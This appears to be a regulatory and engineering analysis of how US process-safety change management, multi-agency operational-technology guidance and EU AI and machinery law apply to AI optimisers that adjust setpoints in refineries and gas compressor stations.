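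**A new setpoint inside the approved limits** should need no review of its own. An example is an optimiser moving a furnace from its usual 380 °C to 390 °C when the approved range is 350 to 400 °C. The appendix lets "the operator" make such changes without review, and there is little reason to treat an optimiser's moves differently once the employer has reviewed the optimiser itself.

However, the appendix also lists changes in operating conditions to improve yield or quality as a source of changes in process technology, and optimisers are meant to improve yield. If an optimiser holds the furnace at 398 °C all year, the tubes may corrode faster even though the temperature never exceeds the limit. The text does not specify when a lasting shift in operating conditions counts as a change in process technology. A site could set its own trigger, such as a monthly average temperature more than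 5 °C above the one its corrosion engineers assumed.

Raising the furnace's safe limit from 400 to 410 °C clearly requires a review and an update of the safety information. The requirement is less clear if engineers widen the optimiser's own narrower range, say from 370–390 °C to 370–395 °C, because the safe limit stays the same. But if the original review relied on tests up to 390 °C, it doesn't cover the new range, so the site should review it again.

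The appendix's reference to program revisions suggests that a retrained policy needs a review. An employer could still argue that the new policy is a replacement in kind because it satisfies the same specification. But very different policies could satisfy a specification that only requires the level to stay within 5 per cent of its target. Konow's experiments are a good reason to reject the argument, because policies trained in the same way could end up on either side of the limits.

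The appendix suggests that a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, and it suggests a hazard study with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments for a complex one. Neither procedure suits a policy that keeps learning while it controls the plant, because the rule requires review before a change and the policy changes continuously. The employer would have to approve the learning method together with fixed limits outside the policy, and the text does not confirm that this would be enough.

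If engineers use an updated simulator only to train a policy, the review can wait until they install the retrained policy. If the optimiser runs the simulator at every decision, each update could count as a change, and a simulator that updates every two hours would need an impractical 12 reviews a day. A workable reading is that the site reviews the updating method once, including the limits on each parameter, and then treats only new equations, new instruments or wider limits as changes. The rule neither supports nor excludes this reading.

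### Trials, staffing and the weakness of internal review

Temporary changes need the same review as permanent ones, plus a time limit. The appendix warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless they are controlled. In the United States, a closed-loop trial like the 35-day run at ENEOS would therefore need an end date, a procedure for restoring the original controls, and new authorisation for any extension.

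Staffing changes can also require a management-of-change review. Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery* cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum on when employers must review personnel changes. If a company gives each operator a second unit to run because an optimiser has taken over routine work, it may have to review the new workload separately from the software.

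All these reviews are internal, so their quality depends on whether the employer has people who understand the policy. The rule also requires a wider hazard analysis by a team that includes someone with experience of the process, but the team has to repeat it only every five years. A site that installs a new policy each quarter would go through 20 versions in that time. Small changes that each pass a checklist could together move the policy's behaviour far from what the team examined.

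### What nine agencies recommend

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance covers machine learning, including RL, in systems that monitor or control physical equipment. BP was among the companies that contributed.

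The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person taking part in the decision (a "human in the loop"). They warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. The advice doesn't ban closed-loop optimisers. Where AI changes the control logic, the agencies suggest requiring a person to step in under certain conditions, such as when a measurement passes a threshold or an alternative sensor gives a conflicting reading. For systems that only give advice, they suggest putting the recommendations through the site's existing change management. That could work for a monthly maintenance plan but not for 96 setpoint recommendations a day.

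The agencies prefer designs in which the plant's network pushes data out and the AI system has no lasting access back in. They recommend one-way links for transfers to business networks.

The fallback should be conventional automation or manual operation. The site should define in advance the performance and safety thresholds at which it switches to the fallback, and include the AI system's failures in its existing safety and incident procedures.

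Testing should begin on dedicated test equipment, where a rough imitation of the plant is enough for quick trials. It should then move to a realistic non-production system that includes real control hardware, and only after that to the plant. CISA and its partners also want the system's inputs and outputs logged under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. An investigator could then tell whether an operator or the optimiser had moved a setpoint.

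The detailed monitoring example in the guidance is a predictive maintenance program that can only read plant data. The guidance has no comparable example for an optimiser that writes setpoints, which is where a refinery would need it most, so engineers have to work out the details from general advice. The agencies also recommend continuously refining models with new plant data. At a US refinery, every refined model that reaches the controls could count as a change that needs review, so the site would have to slow the updates down or group them.

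Another recommendation is to check, before choosing AI, whether an established technology would work. ENEOS had a good case for using AI by that test, because its staff had already tried conventional control on the two valves.

### Reading from the plant and writing to it

A read-only link carries measurements from the plant to a simulator. If the simulator fails, the plant keeps running on its existing controls. An intruder who reaches the simulator may learn confidential details of the process but cannot use the link to move a valve. A wrong recommendation can do harm only if a person enters it into the controls.

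A link that can write setpoints removes that step, so a software fault, a bad model update or an intruder could change the plant's operation directly, possibly within one control cycle. The harm depends on which setpoints the link can change and by how much.

A one-way gateway enforces read-only access in hardware. It sends data out of the control network but has no physical path for data to return, so a software misconfiguration cannot create one. This also prevents any program outside the network from performing closed-loop control. A site that wants both the gateway and closed-loop control can keep the simulator and training outside, supplied with data through the gateway, and run the finished policy on a computer inside the control network. Staff bring in each new version by a separate, controlled transfer, which is also a natural point for the management-of-change review. Big West Oil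 uses a similar arrangement.

This works less well for an optimiser that runs the simulator at every decision, because the simulator must then be inside the control network too. It is a large program that needs maintenance and regular updates.

Allowed ranges limit the damage from a bad setpoint. If a column's steam setpoint is 20 tonnes an hour, the DCS might accept only values between 18 and 22 from the optimiser, in steps of up to 0.2 every five minutes. A faulty optimiser would then need 50 minutes to move the steam to either end of the range, which gives operators time to notice. The check belongs in the DCS because a bad update to the optimiser could both change the setpoint and disable the optimiser's own check.

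The fallback also has to work without any action by the optimiser. The optimiser can send the DCS a counter that increases every minute. If the counter stops for three minutes, the DCS rejects further setpoints from the optimiser and returns to the previous controllers. Operators need a switch that does the same.

None of these requirements corrects a false measurement. A one-way gateway would have passed on the false level reading at Texas City unchanged, and an optimiser acting on that reading could have sent a setpoint well within its allowed range.

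### The EU AI Act and "safety components"

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. An industrial optimiser could be high-risk under Annex III if it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It could also be high-risk under Annex I if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that requires an independent conformity assessment under EU product law.

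The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The preamble adds that a system intended solely for performance optimisation has no safety function.

That helps optimisers with the first test but not with the second, because a program meant only to save energy could still endanger people when it fails. Because of the word "solely", a vendor that also sells its optimiser as a way to prevent dangerous upsets could bring it under the first test, since the provider determines a system's intended purpose.

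The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, before the new definition became law. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

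### A compressor station on a gas network

The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, under the draft, a system counts as high-risk infrastructure AI only if its operator is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. Two stations could therefore run identical optimisers with only one covered. The system must also have a direct protective role, which can include controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

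The likely results for a designated operator, given below, are inferences from the definition and the draft, because the Commission's published examples do not include a compressor optimiser.

| Program at the station | Likely to be a safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends how to share the load | No | It saves energy, and a person enters the change |
| Sets the load split automatically, with separate anti-surge control and trips | Probably not | Its failure should leave the protection working |
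| Moves the surge control line to save energy | Probably | Its failure can weaken the protection |
| Detects surge and opens the recycle valve | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent damage |

The closest official example supports the second row. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* places a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines outside the high-risk class because it does not directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems stay independent. But that tool doesn't change how the pipeline runs. In the road traffic examples, a program that only analyses traffic flow is outside the class, but one that adjusts traffic lights is inside it. A closed-loop optimiser also acts on the equipment, although traffic lights prevent collisions and a load split does not prevent surge.

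Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. A program that detects anomalies in electricity grid data to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown is high-risk, but one that detects them for an operator to check is not. A company whose optimiser warns operators about a compressor could find support for either classification.

The third row matters most for the savings described in the load-sharing studies. A program that adapts the surge margin would probably meet the second test, even though its purpose is economic and a vendor might expect the exclusion for performance optimisation to apply. A misplaced control line can lead to a damaged compressor, and the definition covers danger to property as well as to people.

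### What would follow from a high-risk classification

The Act would require the provider, usually the vendor, to document the system, manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, and build in logging and human oversight. The provider would also have to show that the system is accurate, robust and secure, and monitor it after sale. A pipeline company that built its own optimiser would be the provider. The company using the system would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs. Those people must be able to stop the system and must be made aware of automation bias, which the Act specifically mentions.

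These duties apply to infrastructure systems from 2 December 2027, instead of the original August 2026, and to safety components of products from 2 August 2028. The European Union postponed the dates because standards and national authorities were not ready.

A provider that has sold or installed at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date may keep supplying that type and model without the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This rule suits products that leave a factory identical. If a vendor trains a separate policy for each station, it could claim that they are all one model, but a regulator could treat each policy as new. The regulation does not specify which reading is correct, or whether retraining is a significant change in design.

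Once the duties apply, a learning system does not need a new conformity assessment under the Act for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one. A vendor could therefore describe in advance how it will retrain a policy, what tests each version must pass and what limits stay fixed. A US site could write its management-of-change procedure similarly, though the US rule offers no comparable assurance that this is enough.

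### A refinery unit

Oil refining is not on the Annex III list. An optimiser on a crude distillation column or a hydrotreater is therefore unlikely to count as high-risk infrastructure AI, even though its failure could release more dangerous material than a load-sharing error at a compressor station. A refinery that also supplies a town's heating network might have to assess the systems that control that supply.

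The product route also covers few of these programs. A program that saves steam is not normally a safety component of the column, and a refinery that installs it on an existing unit is not selling a new product. A learned program that replaced the protective shutdown on a furnace or pressure vessel would need much closer scrutiny.

Refineries are still subject to the EU's Seveso III Directive on major accidents involving dangerous substances, which requires sites with large quantities of them to have procedures for planning modifications. The directive treats an optimiser like any other modification and has no special tests for learned software. The AI Act also requires providers and users of any AI system, high-risk or not, to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but since the July amendment they no longer have to guarantee any level of knowledge.

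### Machinery law and safety standards

EU law generally treats a gas compressor as machinery, so the new Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, may matter more to a compressor manufacturer than the AI Act does. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, corrected from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions. It requires independent assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. These could include a learned anti-surge controller, but probably not a load-sharing optimiser above a conventional anti-surge controller.

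If a station operator adds an optimiser to an existing compressor, the regulation can treat this as a substantial modification, which would give the operator the manufacturer's duties. This applies only if the manufacturer had not planned for the change and the change creates a hazard, or increases a risk, that requires further protective measures. An optimiser confined to the manufacturer's operating range, with the protection unchanged, should not count as a substantial modification.

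The July amendment also means that most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that no harmonised machinery standards on AI are available yet, but that the regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full.

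International standards add little that an engineer could certify against. The technical report *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) is guidance only. It distinguishes AI that forms part of a safety function, AI outside the function that can still affect it indirectly, and AI separate enough to have no effect on it. An optimiser that pushes a plant closer to its trips belongs in the second group, even if it shares no equipment with them. CISA and its partners found that current AI standards are written mainly for office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical plants require. IEC 61511 remains the established standard for the trips themselves, and an optimiser is easiest to approve when it leaves the trip system alone.
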